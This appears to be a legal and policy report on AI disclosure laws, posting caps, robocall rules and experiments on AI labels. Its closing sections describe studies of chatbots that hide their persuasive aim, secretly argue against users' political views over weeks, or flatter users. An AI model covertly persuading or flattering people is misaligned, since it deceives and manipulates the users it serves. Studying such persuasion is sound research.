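The refusal is only preliminary. A company seeking an early injunction has to show that it will probably win, and xAI may fail to show that now and still win at trial. It can also cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report on their content moderation. That was also a transparency duty that a company could meet by publishing a document. The best distinction is that the moderation law made companies explain how they handle contested categories such as hate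 speech, whereas a list of datasets describes how a company built its product. But a developer that regards its choice of data as an editorial judgment will not accept this distinction, and TechFreedom's Barthold makes that argument for AI companies generally.

### Health warnings on social media

Warnings about social media's effects on young people raise the same question in a more commercial setting than satirical video, because platforms sell a service. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have made platforms show young users notices about how social media affects their health, but a federal judge blocked it in November 2025, before it took effect. Under *Zauderer*, the government may require only factual and uncontroversial information, and researchers disagree about how much harm social media does.

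California's version, AB 56, was due to start in January 2027 and also raises the question of how large a required warning can be. After three hours' use in a day, a young user would see a warning covering at least 75% of the screen for 30 seconds. In his 2025 judgment, Mendez relied on an earlier Ninth Circuit ruling against a San Francisco ordinance that required health warnings to fill 20% of advertisements for sugary drinks. The Ninth Circuit found that share unjustified or unduly burdensome. California will have to justify a share almost four times as large, although a platform's screen is not an advertisement and the warning would be temporary.

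### What seems to separate the survivors

The table compares the disclosures that judges let stand with those they blocked on free speech grounds, which leaves out AB 2655.

| Feature | Let stand | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A company's account of its own product | Election speech, including satire; young people's use of social media |
| Message | Facts about training data | A disputed claim about health; a notice that spoils a joke |
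| Size | A page on the developer's website; a spoken notice at intervals (in 2024 only) | Type as large as the largest in the video, throughout |
| Who may sue | AB 2013 gives the public no special right | Anyone who received the video, under AB 2839 |

The pattern rests on few rulings, two of them by Judge Mendez in the same case. AB 2839 combined a political setting, a very large label and an almost unlimited class of plaintiffs, so nobody can say how it would have fared with a small label and a short list of people entitled to sue, and Mendez's two orders suggest different answers.

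No court has yet decided whether a bot disclosure law like SB 1001 is constitutional. The case against Noom settled before the court ruled on the bot claim. SB 1001 looks easier to defend than AB 2839 on most rows of the table. Its notice can be a short, plainly factual statement in a profile, such as "This account is automated." Operators choose the wording, and a member of the public can sue only after losing money or property.

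The part of SB 1001 that covers elections is the most vulnerable to legal challenge. Its defenders, including Weaver, rely on the less strict test that the Supreme Court used for disclaimers on campaign advertisements, and Mendez refused to apply that test to the labels in AB 2839. He refused partly because of satirists' creative work, and a bot pretending to be an undecided voter is seldom creative work of that kind. Another judge could therefore accept the comparison between bot disclosures and campaign disclaimers.

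## Time, place and manner: the law of content-neutral limits

California's ban on election deepfakes drew strict scrutiny because it singled out a subject. A court should judge a law that caps the number of posts regardless of their content by the less demanding test for limits on the time, place or manner of speech. Judges developed that test in disputes over parades, loudspeakers and tents, and courts have only begun to apply it to numerical limits online.

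### Parades, sound trucks and tents

In 1939 groups of 15 to 20 Jehovah's Witnesses walked in single file through Manchester, New Hampshire, carrying placards and leaflets. They had no parade licence, and the state fined them. In *Cox v. New Hampshire* (1941), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the licensing law, because officials could consider only whether a march's time, place and manner would unduly disturb the public. Frischmann and Benesch trace the phrase "time, place and manner" to this case and quote Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes's reasoning that civil liberties depend on an organised society that keeps public order.

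Trenton, New Jersey, barred from its streets any vehicle that emitted "loud and raucous noises", and convicted a man who had apparently used a sound truck to comment on a labour dispute. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction five to four, according to *Kovacs v. Cooper*, an encyclopaedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University. No opinion had a majority. The lead opinion in *Kovacs v. Cooper* (1949) reasoned that a passer-by can refuse a pamphlet but is "practically helpless" to escape a loudspeaker. It added that a citywide ban on all amplification would probably be unconstitutional.

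The opinion also rejected the argument that sound trucks deserve protection because they reach many people easily and cheaply. Defenders of bots make much the same argument today. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, thought the low cost mattered a great deal, since people without money cannot buy newspapers or radio stations. Justice Robert Jackson took the opposite view in a separate opinion, denying that Kovacs had any freedom to "drown out the natural speech of others" (quoted in the University of Virginia's *Free Speech* database).

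A year before *Kovacs*, the Court struck down a loudspeaker ordinance in Lockport, New York, because it let the police chief grant or refuse permission as he liked. A law that capped posts but let an official waive the cap at will would have the same problem.

Under the modern test, a limit must be justified without reference to the content of the speech, be narrowly tailored to a significant government interest, and leave open ample alternative channels for communication. The Court set out this test in *Clark v. Community for Creative Non-Violence* (1984), in which protesters against homelessness wanted to sleep in symbolic tent cities in Washington's parks. The Court upheld the Park Service's camping ban because the protesters could make their point in many other ways.

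*Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989) made the narrow-tailoring requirement easier to satisfy. New York City required performers at a Central Park bandshell to use the city's sound system and technician to keep the volume down. The Court held that the city did not have to choose the least restrictive way of controlling noise, which is the main practical difference from strict scrutiny.

### What makes a law neutral

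For years courts disagreed about whether to judge a law's neutrality by its text or by the government's purpose. Under *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a law is content-neutral only if both are neutral. The Arizona town restricted signs directing people to an event much more tightly than political signs, and it cited a small church for the signs advertising its services. The town said it cared only about traffic safety and appearance, but the Court held that a neutral purpose does not make a law content-neutral if its text distinguishes speech by subject.

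Under this rule, exemptions that make a law more lenient can also make it unconstitutional. Springfield, Illinois, banned spoken requests for immediate cash in its downtown but allowed signs and requests for later donations. A federal appeals court upheld the ordinance before *Reed* and struck it down on rehearing afterwards, although the judges noted that these distinctions seemed to make it less restrictive.

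*City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022) relaxed the rule a little. Austin, Texas, treated signs advertising something on the same premises differently from signs advertising something elsewhere. An official had to read a sign to classify it, but the Court held that this alone did not make the law content-based, because the distinction depended on the sign's location and not its message. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by two others, argued in dissent that the majority had abandoned *Reed*. After *Austin*, a posting cap that counted original posts but not replies would probably still be content-neutral, even if someone had to look at a post to tell whether it was a reply.

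### A cap of 50 posts a day

Suppose a state bars social networks with more than a million users from publishing more than 50 posts a day from any one account. The text of the law is neutral because a platform can apply it by counting posts, but the legislature's purpose could still be a problem. The law has a neutral justification if its sponsors say they want to keep search results and replies usable. But if they say they want less misinformation about vaccines, a court could find that they were regulating what people say by limiting how often they say it.

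The sponsors would also face requests for exemptions. A newspaper might post 200 times on election night, and a weather service might do the same during a hurricane. An exemption for "news" or "emergency information" would make the cap content-based under *Reed*. Raising the limit for every account more than a year old, whatever it posts about, would be safer, although spammers could then buy old accounts.

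Under *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), a case about cable television, the state must also show that the harms of flooding are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will in fact reduce them. The 22 million comments on net neutrality are good evidence of flooding at a federal agency, but little evidence that readers of a social network cannot find one another's posts.

Narrow tailoring is the hardest part of the test. Suppose 20,000 of the network's accounts post more than 50 times on an ordinary day, and 5,000 of them belong to spammers. The cap would cut off 15,000 lawful speakers, including customer service desks, live sports accounts and people having long arguments. It would also miss the organiser in the ballot measure example, whose 1,000 bots each post 40 times a day, because all 40,000 posts would comply.

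In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that kept people off the pavement within 35 feet of the entrances to abortion clinics. The Court agreed that the law was content-neutral, since a person could break it just by standing there in silence. But the state's evidence of crowding came mostly from one Boston clinic on Saturday mornings, and the state had not seriously tried narrower measures, such as prosecuting people who blocked doors. The Court said that the government must show that such measures would fail, "not simply that the chosen route is easier".

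A state defending the 50-post cap would therefore have to explain why it had not started with lower limits for new accounts, or with penalties for people who run networks of fake accounts. It would have a stronger argument that the cap leaves open alternative channels, because users can write longer posts, use another service or wait until midnight, though waiting does not help someone reporting live from a protest.

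The cap would probably face intermediate scrutiny and could well fail it, because it would burden many lawful speakers and would not stop an organiser from spreading messages across accounts. A limit of 500 posts would be easier to defend because far fewer people would reach it, and those who did would more often be using software.

### Virginia's one-hour limit

The closest court case to this hypothetical concerns a Virginia law, SB 854, that limits users under 16 to one hour a day on each social media app unless a parent changes the limit. The limit applies to reading and watching as well as posting. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and YouTube, sued, and Virginia defended the law as a time, place and manner rule.

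In February 2026, in *NetChoice v. Jones*, Judge Patricia Tolliver Giles of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia blocked the state's law while the case continues. Her opinion relies first on the law's exemptions for services consisting primarily of news, sports, entertainment, online shopping, interactive gaming or material chosen by the provider. Virginia explained that binge-watching the cartoon *Bluey* was less harmful than "doomscrolling on Instagram". Giles took this as proof that the state favored some speech over other speech, so she applied strict scrutiny.

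She then found that the law would probably fail intermediate scrutiny too. It made all users, including adults, go through an age check before reading lawful material. A child needed a parent's consent to watch a church service longer than an hour on YouTube, but not to watch similar programming on a streaming service. The law also did not cover video games, although the World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder.

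The objection about games is the weakest part of the ruling. In *TikTok* the Supreme Court said that under intermediate scrutiny the government need not deal with every aspect of a problem at once. The objection about age checks is stronger, but it would not apply to a 50-post cap that covered everyone, because a platform can count posts without knowing who wrote them.

Virginia appealed, arguing that its law only "creates a default setting" (MediaPost's *Time Limits For Social Media Unconstitutional, NetChoice Argues*). In August 2026 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, refused, two to one, to lift the block during the appeal (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits*). At the later hearing one judge said the law had a "big brother atmosphere" and suggested he would side with Giles (Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees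 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits*). No decision was known as of early December.

Other appeals courts have been more receptive to laws that restrict minors' use of social media. The Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio in June 2026, a decision Masnick and Gellis attribute to "moral panic" in *netchoice*, a collection of Techdirt posts. In October the Eleventh Circuit rejected NetChoice's challenge to a Georgia law, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law Restricting Under-16-Year-Old Social Media* (2026).

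The same court found Florida's restrictions likely constitutional. MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026) quotes the court's remark that "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected", which suggests that the judges thought the restrictions did not favor one kind of speech. These rulings concern children, whom states have more power to protect, so they offer only limited support to a state that wants to cap adults' posts.

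### Delays and forwarding limits

Frischmann and Benesch argue that such rules belong to an old tradition. In their view, disputes over time, place and manner were always about how far a speaker may go to get the attention of people who are doing something else. Online, "time" can mean how long a message takes to arrive, and "manner" can mean how easily one person can forward it to thousands.

In one analogy, a speech environment is a shared pasture, where too many sheep can ruin the grass and sheep and donkeys can fight. Rules about time, place and manner suit problems of crowding and interference between users, but not harms that come from what the speech produces, because a rule aimed at those harms will almost always be content-based. Flooding is a crowding problem in this scheme, so a volume limit suits it.

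Their more practical proposals include a legal limit on forwarding messages, like WhatsApp's. Another would delay messages between strangers by a few minutes but deliver those between close contacts at once. They think the delay would still be neutral because it depends on the relationship between sender and recipient, not on who they are. They also suggest alerting people before they share something, perhaps at random so that users do not learn to ignore the alerts.

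Frischmann and Benesch include two examples that they expect to fail even intermediate scrutiny, to show the limits of the idea. They do not name the two at that point, but they probably mean a rule making broadband providers delay all international traffic by five seconds and a rule making platforms do the same. Both rules would be neutral but hard to defend as narrowly tailored, because a government would struggle to explain why it chose five seconds and not two. A law requiring warnings like the ones TikTok puts on sensitive videos would fail the earlier test of neutrality, because a platform has to judge the content to decide which videos need one.

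In 2022 Senators Amy Klobuchar and Cynthia Lummis proposed the Nudge Act, which would have had the Federal Trade Commission write such rules after further research. The legal scholar Ellen Goodman thought the measures would probably not survive a First Amendment challenge, even though they were content-neutral.

Frischmann and Benesch argue that the government's interest in reducing the spread of false information would support a forwarding limit. This argument is risky because whether information is false depends on its content, so a court could hold that the state had failed to justify the limit without reference to content. The state would be wiser to justify the limit by volume alone. It would also need evidence that the limit works, but *Fact and Friction*, a study of WhatsApp's restrictions by legal and technical scholars, found many ways around them.

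### Quantity as speech

The most serious precedent against volume limits is *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a campaign finance case in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal limit of $1,000 a year on independent spending on a candidate. The Court reasoned that limiting spending reduces the quantity of expression, because it restricts how many issues people discuss, how deeply they explore them and how many people they reach. A full-page newspaper advertisement then cost almost seven times the limit.

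In *Buckley*, private parties defending the law cited *Kovacs*. The Court replied that Trenton's ordinance controlled how a person operated a sound truck, but not "the extent of its proper use". On that reading, a city may limit how loudly a person speaks but not how much he says in a day. A cap of 50 posts limits how much he says. A five-second delay is much closer to a volume limit, so it is less vulnerable under *Buckley*.

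The state can reply that the spending limit restricted nearly every means of reaching the public, whereas a posting cap restricts one and leaves the speaker free to use the others. In *Clark*, the Court also upheld a ban on sleeping that could reduce the total amount of speech. It accepted that the ban would restrict the extent and duration of the protest, although people could still keep a vigil day and night by taking turns. But the state's reply is weaker if every large platform has to apply the cap, because together those platforms carry a great deal of public debate.

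In *Buckley*, the Court also rejected the idea that the government may restrict some people's speech "to enhance the relative voice of others". People often defend limits on flooding in those terms, saying that loud accounts must be quieter so that ordinary users can be heard. A state would be safer defending its cap as a protection for readers who cannot find what they are looking for. That argument is close to Jackson's point about drowning out natural speech, but no other justice joined his opinion.

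Wright (2020), in *Time, Place, and Manner Restrictions on Speech*, argues that the whole category is arbitrary because any such restriction can reasonably be redescribed as an absolute ban, and any ban as a restriction. For example, a limit of 50 posts a day is also a complete ban on the fifty-first. Courts still use the distinction, but his argument helps explain why a judge who dislikes a cap can usually find a way to describe it as a ban.

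### Platforms as editors and as places

A posting cap also restricts the platforms. In *Moody v. NetChoice* the Supreme Court said that Facebook and YouTube engage in expression when they choose and arrange other people's posts for their main feeds. Texas had tried to make platforms carry posts they wanted to remove, whereas a cap would make them drop posts they wanted to carry, like a state law limiting a newspaper to two letters a year from any one reader.

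Platforms have a First Amendment claim of their own, but it does not automatically bring strict scrutiny. In *Turner* the Court accepted that cable companies are speakers who choose which channels to carry, but still applied intermediate scrutiny to a law requiring them to carry local stations. It upheld that law in 1997 by five votes to four. *Moody* rules out laws meant to correct the balance of opinion on a platform, so a state that defended its cap as a way to stop one side from dominating would lose.

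A different objection is that *Cox*, *Kovacs* and *Clark* were about streets and parks, which the government owns and must share among their users, whereas a social network is private property. Frischmann and Benesch answer that sign ordinances, zoning laws and noise rules apply to private land too, and many of Austin's billboards stood on it. The objection is therefore a weak reason for refusing to apply the test.

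It is stronger as a reason why the government might lose under the test. People on a social network can mute or unfollow an account that posts too much, so they are more like a passer-by who refuses a pamphlet than a resident who can't escape a loudspeaker. They have less control over search results, hashtags and replies, so limiting how often one account can appear there would fit the captive-listener argument better than capping everything the account posts.

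Platforms can also set their own caps, as several do. A court could treat these caps as a less restrictive alternative, just as Giles pointed to the parental controls that companies already offer.

### A cap on bots alone

A legislature might cap only bots to spare human speakers. This would put far less lawful speech at risk and let the state set a much lower cap. But the law would then single out a class of speaker, as a disclosure rule does, so the state would have to show that it was not acting on a preference about content. Virginia made the mistake of saying openly that it thought users' posts were more harmful than professional programmes. A state that capped bots because "bots spread lies" would make the same mistake.

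The state could argue instead that software lets one person post thousands of times an hour, whatever the posts are about. *Kovacs* supports this argument because Trenton restricted machines that amplify a voice but not the unaided voice. This is probably the best argument for a cap that applies only to bots, and the robocall cases also support it.

The greater difficulty with a cap on bots is practical, because the platform must first decide which accounts are bots, while a general cap requires only a count. Detectors make mistakes, so a cap on bots would raise the same worry about unmasking anonymous speakers as a disclosure rule, and would lose one of the main advantages of a content-neutral limit.

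An operator could also avoid detection by posting more slowly. A limit of five posts a day for bots and 50 for people would give every operator an incentive to make its bots look human.

### Thirty years of robocall cases

Telephone law avoids much of this difficulty, because the caller knows whether a call uses a recording and the recipient can often tell. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bars most calls to mobile phones and homes that use an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the recipient has agreed to them. Recipients can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law wilfully. They don't have to prove that the call deceived them or cost them money, which makes the Act far easier for private people to enforce than California's bot law.

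The Telephone Consumer Protection Act bars the calls it covers until the recipient consents, then sets no general limit on how many the caller may make. It regulates speech by machine, and courts have treated its core as a content-neutral rule. In *Moser v. FCC* (1995), the Ninth Circuit upheld the ban on prerecorded calls to homes. The statute itself did not distinguish calls by subject, Congress had evidence that people found automated calls especially intrusive, and callers could still use live staff or get consent first.

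The Eighth Circuit reached the same result that year in *Van Bergen v. Minnesota*, although the plaintiff was a candidate for governor who wanted to make automated campaign calls. Minnesota's law allowed some recorded calls, such as those from schools to parents and from employers to staff. The court thought these exceptions depended on an existing relationship, which implied consent, and not on the message's content.

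*Reed* made courts look harder at exceptions. South Carolina's law applied only to automated calls that were political or tried to sell something, and police arrested Robert Cahaly, a political consultant, over calls he made in 2010. In *Cahaly v. Larosa* (2015), the Fourth Circuit held that the law was content-based and struck it down. The court listed milder measures the state could have used, including limits on calling hours, do-not-call lists, and a disclosure rule requiring callers to identify themselves.

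In *Patriotic Veterans v. Zoeller* (2017), the Seventh Circuit upheld Indiana's ban on unsolicited recorded messages because it resembled Minnesota's. A veterans' group had wanted to send recorded political messages. The law made exceptions for schools, employers and callers with an existing relationship to the recipient. Like the court in the Minnesota case, the Seventh Circuit read these exceptions as based on who was calling whom. The judges observed that every call takes some of the phone owner's time and attention.

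The Supreme Court took up the federal Act in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020). In 2015 Congress had exempted calls made to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the government. Political consultants argued that this exception made the whole ban content-based, and they hoped the Court would strike it down. Six justices agreed that the exception violated the First Amendment, but seven voted to remove the exception and keep the ban, so the consultants still could not make their calls.

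*Barr* is encouraging for a legislature that wants to cap synthetic speech, because a court may strike an unlawful exemption and leave the rest of the law in place. That outcome is not guaranteed. The Court relied partly on a clause in the communications statute that preserves the remaining provisions when one is struck down, and on the ban's having operated without the exception for more than 20 years.

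The robocall cases also depend on the use of the telephone. A call interrupts people at home or wherever they carry their phones, so the state has a strong interest in protecting their privacy. Robocalls would be a fair comparison for unsolicited direct messages from bots, but not for public posts that readers scroll past.

### Spam and the anonymous sender

Virginia's junk email law made it a felony to send unsolicited bulk email with falsified routing information to more than 10,000 recipients in 24 hours, 100,000 in 30 days or a million in a year. Jeremy Jaynes sent more than 50,000 of these emails to AOL subscribers over three days in 2003, and a court sentenced him to nine years in prison.

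In *Jaynes v. Commonwealth* (2008), the Supreme Court of Virginia reversed its own earlier decision and struck the law down. The court objected to the ban on falsifying the technical information that can trace an email to its sender, not to the law's numerical thresholds. Anyone who wants to send email anonymously has to falsify that information, and the ban covered political and religious messages as well as advertising. The court noted that publishing the *Federalist Papers* by email under the pen name "Publius" would have been a crime. The law therefore faced strict scrutiny as a burden on anonymous speech.

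Congress had already passed a narrower law, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which applies to commercial email, bars misleading headers and requires senders to stop when a recipient asks. It sets no limit on volume, so a company may lawfully send ten million advertisements in a day. *Jaynes* suggests that a volume threshold can be upheld if the law does not also take away the speaker's anonymity. A posting cap that required proof of identity to stop people opening extra accounts would face the same problem, and proof of personhood would avoid it only if it kept users anonymous.

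### Cloned voices and the FCC

In February 2024, weeks after robocalls in New Hampshire imitated President Biden, the FCC unanimously ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the 1991 Act. Swenson (2024), in the Associated Press report *It seems like something from the far-off future*, describes the ruling as a message that the agency would not tolerate using the technology to scam people or mislead voters.

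The ruling covers clones of real people's voices, according to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2024). It also confirms that the Act applies when a live agent chooses which recorded phrases to play. Consumer Finance Monitor's *TCPA unsolicited robocall ban now includes AI-generated voices* (2024), a law firm's account, states that businesses need prior written consent for telemarketing calls that use AI-generated voices. The ruling does not cover a salesperson who reads a chatbot's script aloud, because she is using her own voice.

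Requiring consent for calls that use a machine-generated voice is formally a provenance rule, since it depends on how the voice was produced. But it also limits volume, because a caller who must first get each person's consent cannot call a million strangers. It therefore addresses both deception and flooding, which neither a label nor a cap does alone. Like every rule in this field, it is weak against fraudsters abroad, who will not ask for consent. The FCC used a different law, which forbids falsifying caller ID, when it fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the Biden calls, $6 million.

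The ruling lost some of its force in June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a case about fax advertisements. The Court held by six votes to three that trial courts did not have to follow the FCC's view that the 1991 Act does not cover faxes received through online services. Judges in private lawsuits must now interpret the Act for themselves and give the agency's reading only appropriate respect. Some trial courts have since disagreed with the FCC about whether a text message counts as a call under part of the Act.

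A defendant could argue that a fluent AI voice is not "artificial" in the sense Congress intended in 1991. The argument is unlikely to succeed, because a software-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense. Calls in which a person chooses recorded phrases are more open to dispute, because a person is taking part in the conversation.

The FCC has since proposed or adopted further rules that have not fully taken effect. In 2024 it proposed requiring callers to disclose their use of AI. In 2026 Shankaran, whose company CallSphere sells AI telephone agents, described that rule as unsettled and advised callers to disclose anyway. In January 2026 the FCC postponed part of another rule, under which a person who told a company to stop one type of robocall or text would have stopped them all. The new start date is January 31, 2027, according to Orrick's *FCC extends robocall consent revocation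 rule waiver to January 2027* (2026). Until then, someone who replies "stop" to a bank's delivery notices may still get its automated messages on unrelated matters.

In March 2026 the FCC proposed measures on the supply of telephone numbers and on foreign call centres. MS Law Group's *FCC Makes It Official* page describes the proposals as an escalation of robocall enforcement. If the FCC adopts them, they could do more against flooding than the 2024 ruling, because a caller needs numbers to call from whether the voice is human or synthetic.

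### Whether anyone has capped synthetic speech

No legislature appears to have enacted a general limit on the volume of synthetic speech. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* sorts American chatbot bills under headings that include disclosure, age checks, content safety, data protection and liability, and none of the headings concerns quantity.

Telephone law comes closest to a content-neutral limit on synthetic speech. When the FCC exempts a type of artificial or prerecorded call to homes from the consent rule, the TRACED Act of 2019 requires it to limit how many such calls a caller may make to the same person. The FCC set the limit for most exempt types at three calls in any 30 days, starting in July 2023. Because the 2024 ruling counts AI voices as artificial, the limit also covers a campaign that calls landlines with a cloned voice without consent. Enforcing the limit doesn't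 require detecting a bot, because households can count the calls they receive.

Since 2021, Florida has barred sellers from making more than three sales calls to one person in 24 hours on the same subject, whether a human or a machine is speaking. The rule applies only to commercial calls, which the First Amendment protects less than political ones, so it is a weak precedent for capping posts about a ballot measure. Florida's limit and the federal one also cap calls to each recipient rather than total calls, so a caller who rings a million homes three times each complies with the federal limit.

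## Experiments on labels and on slowing the spread of messages

A government defending a label or cap in court usually has to show that the rule reduces the harm it targets, and experiments can supply part of that evidence. Researchers have tested AI labels many times, mostly in online surveys. They have tested caps and delays much less, and some of the best-known results on those come from mathematical models.

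### Labels on persuasive text

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed each of 1,601 Americans a message written by the model GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

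Support rose by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label made no detectable difference. Support rose 0.1 points more among people who saw the label than among people who saw none, with a margin of error from 1.7 points less to 2.0 points more. The label therefore removed less than a fifth of the message's effect, and perhaps none of it. About 95% of the people who saw the label believed it, so the result can't be explained by people overlooking it.

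The experiment tested only messages in a dry, evidence-based style, on issues about which few people hold strong views. The label also described the AI as an expert, which a legally required notice would not do.

A label can make people trust a text less without changing their minds about its subject. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, gave 3,861 British adults a mock BBC article about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Half saw a label at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated the article. The label lowered the article's accuracy rating by 0.16 on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the policy, but did not significantly change support for it. The researchers drew their sample at random from British addresses, so the result is more likely to hold for the whole public than a result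 from a panel of volunteers. But they ran the survey in mid-2024, when many people had heard little about generative AI.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested the EU's bot disclosure rule in live conversations a week before the rule took effect. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults chatted with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice. Another saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner during it. The last group saw the same label and also read the bot's instructions, which included the side it would take and an order to conceal that it was trying to persuade.

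Attitudes moved 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice, 13.1 with the label, and 6.3 with the label and the instructions. The label alone didn't reduce the shift because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. At least 98% of each group said they had talked to one, and almost 30% of those who saw no label later remembered seeing one.

Disclosing the bot's purpose therefore worked much better than disclosing that it was a bot, but the result has limits. The researchers chose policies on which earlier participants had been easy to persuade. They also required each participant to send at least two messages, whereas a voter who learned of the bot's purpose could leave. The fuller notice made people more willing to punish the campaign behind the bot, so a campaign would have good reason to describe the bot's purpose vaguely.

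In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. A notice that the chatbot was AI did not significantly change what they thought of it. Warnings about the flattery made it seem less objective but had limited effect on how far people accepted its advice.

### Labels on headlines and pictures

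Labels have a clearer effect on whether people believe a factual claim. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments in which 4,976 Americans and Britons saw news headlines. In the first, conducted in 2023, an AI label lowered ratings of headlines by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 9.3 points for a label saying "false". The AI label lowered ratings of both true and false headlines, including those that people had written. In the second, the label had no significant effect when participants learned that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft, which suggests that people who get no explanation assume that AI did everything.

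In late 2023, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI images that had actually circulated (*Labeling AI-generated media online*, 2025). In the first of two experiments, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. That is a small effect by the usual rule of thumb. A "manipulated" label reduced belief by 0.27. The "AI-generated" label had little effect on people's stated willingness to share or like the post. Every image was misleading, so the experiments could not show how a label affects a true post.

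Later researchers added true posts, and labels did worse. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people in the EU and the United States 24 posts that combined real or AI-made pictures with true or false claims. One post paired an AI-made picture with the true claim that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of *Wednesday*. Some participants saw no labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw a mixture of correct and wrong ones.

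With labels, people rejected false claims beside AI images slightly more often, 84.9% of the time compared with 82.1% without them. But they were also more likely to reject true claims beside AI images and to accept false claims beside real photographs. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. People seem to have treated the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true, although it only describes how the image was made.

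*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger experiments, with 11,044 participants. Labels on AI images in political news posts also lowered belief in these posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. This is a form of overblocking, even though the posts stay online.

Studies of AI labels have found different effects. *It Works When It Works* reports that labels on political images made people think a human had done less of the work, whether or not this was true, but did not change how much they believed the claims or how willing they were to engage with the posts. The Debrief describes a smaller experiment, with just over 400 participants, in which AI labels made false posts about science seem more credible and correct ones less credible. The differences may come from the topics, the wording or the year, and no single number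 for the effect of an AI label would be reliable.

Nearly all these studies asked people what they believed or would do. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) also measured demand for a news outlet's newsletter. They gave 2,870 British adults the same article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image, with and without a credit or label. Demand changed little on average. But many participants thought the real photograph was synthetic, and labels did little to correct this mistake. Demand was about 10 percentage points lower among participants who believed a picture was AI-made, even when it was real.

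*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label content under EU law, cites research in which engagement fell for labelled posts, and notes that this could discourage people from disclosing their use of AI. Publishers may therefore expect a label to reduce their readership.

### Items without a label

No platform will label every AI image, and people who see labels on some images may conclude that the unlabelled ones are real. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect. Altay and Gilardi looked for something similar in headlines and found no significant effect.

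In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan found that labelling some AI images raised belief in unlabelled pictures. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered images. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images carried a label. Labels reduced belief that the pictured event was real by about 0.27 standard deviations. Belief in unlabelled pictures rose by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much.

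On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered belief in the labelled item by about 0.091, and exposure to labels raised belief in unlabelled items by about 0.019. If both effects stayed the same whatever share of AI images carried labels, labelling fewer than about one in six would make people believe AI images more, on average, than labelling none. That assumption is doubtful, because people who rarely see a label may infer nothing from its absence.

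Part of the increase may also be harmless or even useful. When the researchers separated the unlabelled pictures into real photographs and AI images, the increase was statistically significant for the real photographs, which people were right to believe. It was smaller and not significant for the AI images, but the sample was too small to establish that the two increases differ.

Later evidence is divided. The experiments with 11,044 people also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* reports almost no total effect, which it attributes to two effects that cancel out. Labels made later unlabelled images seem more authentic, but also made people more sceptical of images in general.

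### Hidden and open persuasion

Most experiments on persuasion pay people to discuss a topic that the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

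For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used the chatbot without those instructions. At the end, one of those two groups had a single conversation with a bot that argued openly against their view, while everyone else chatted about something unrelated.

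Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. The researchers also treated a monthly payment of $1,500 as a hypothetical ballot measure. The hidden argument shifted support by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (margin of error −1.6 to 3.7), while the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

The hidden argument had a weak effect partly because people rarely received it. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen basic income mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never saw it. When the chatbot raised the subject, it used a median of 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered more chances to bring it up received more than twice as many arguments, but their views shifted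 no more than other people's.

Timing also favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. Among people who had an opening for the subject within 24 hours of the final survey, the hidden argument's effect was about 0.10 standard deviations. This was larger than its overall effect but less than a third of the open conversation's.

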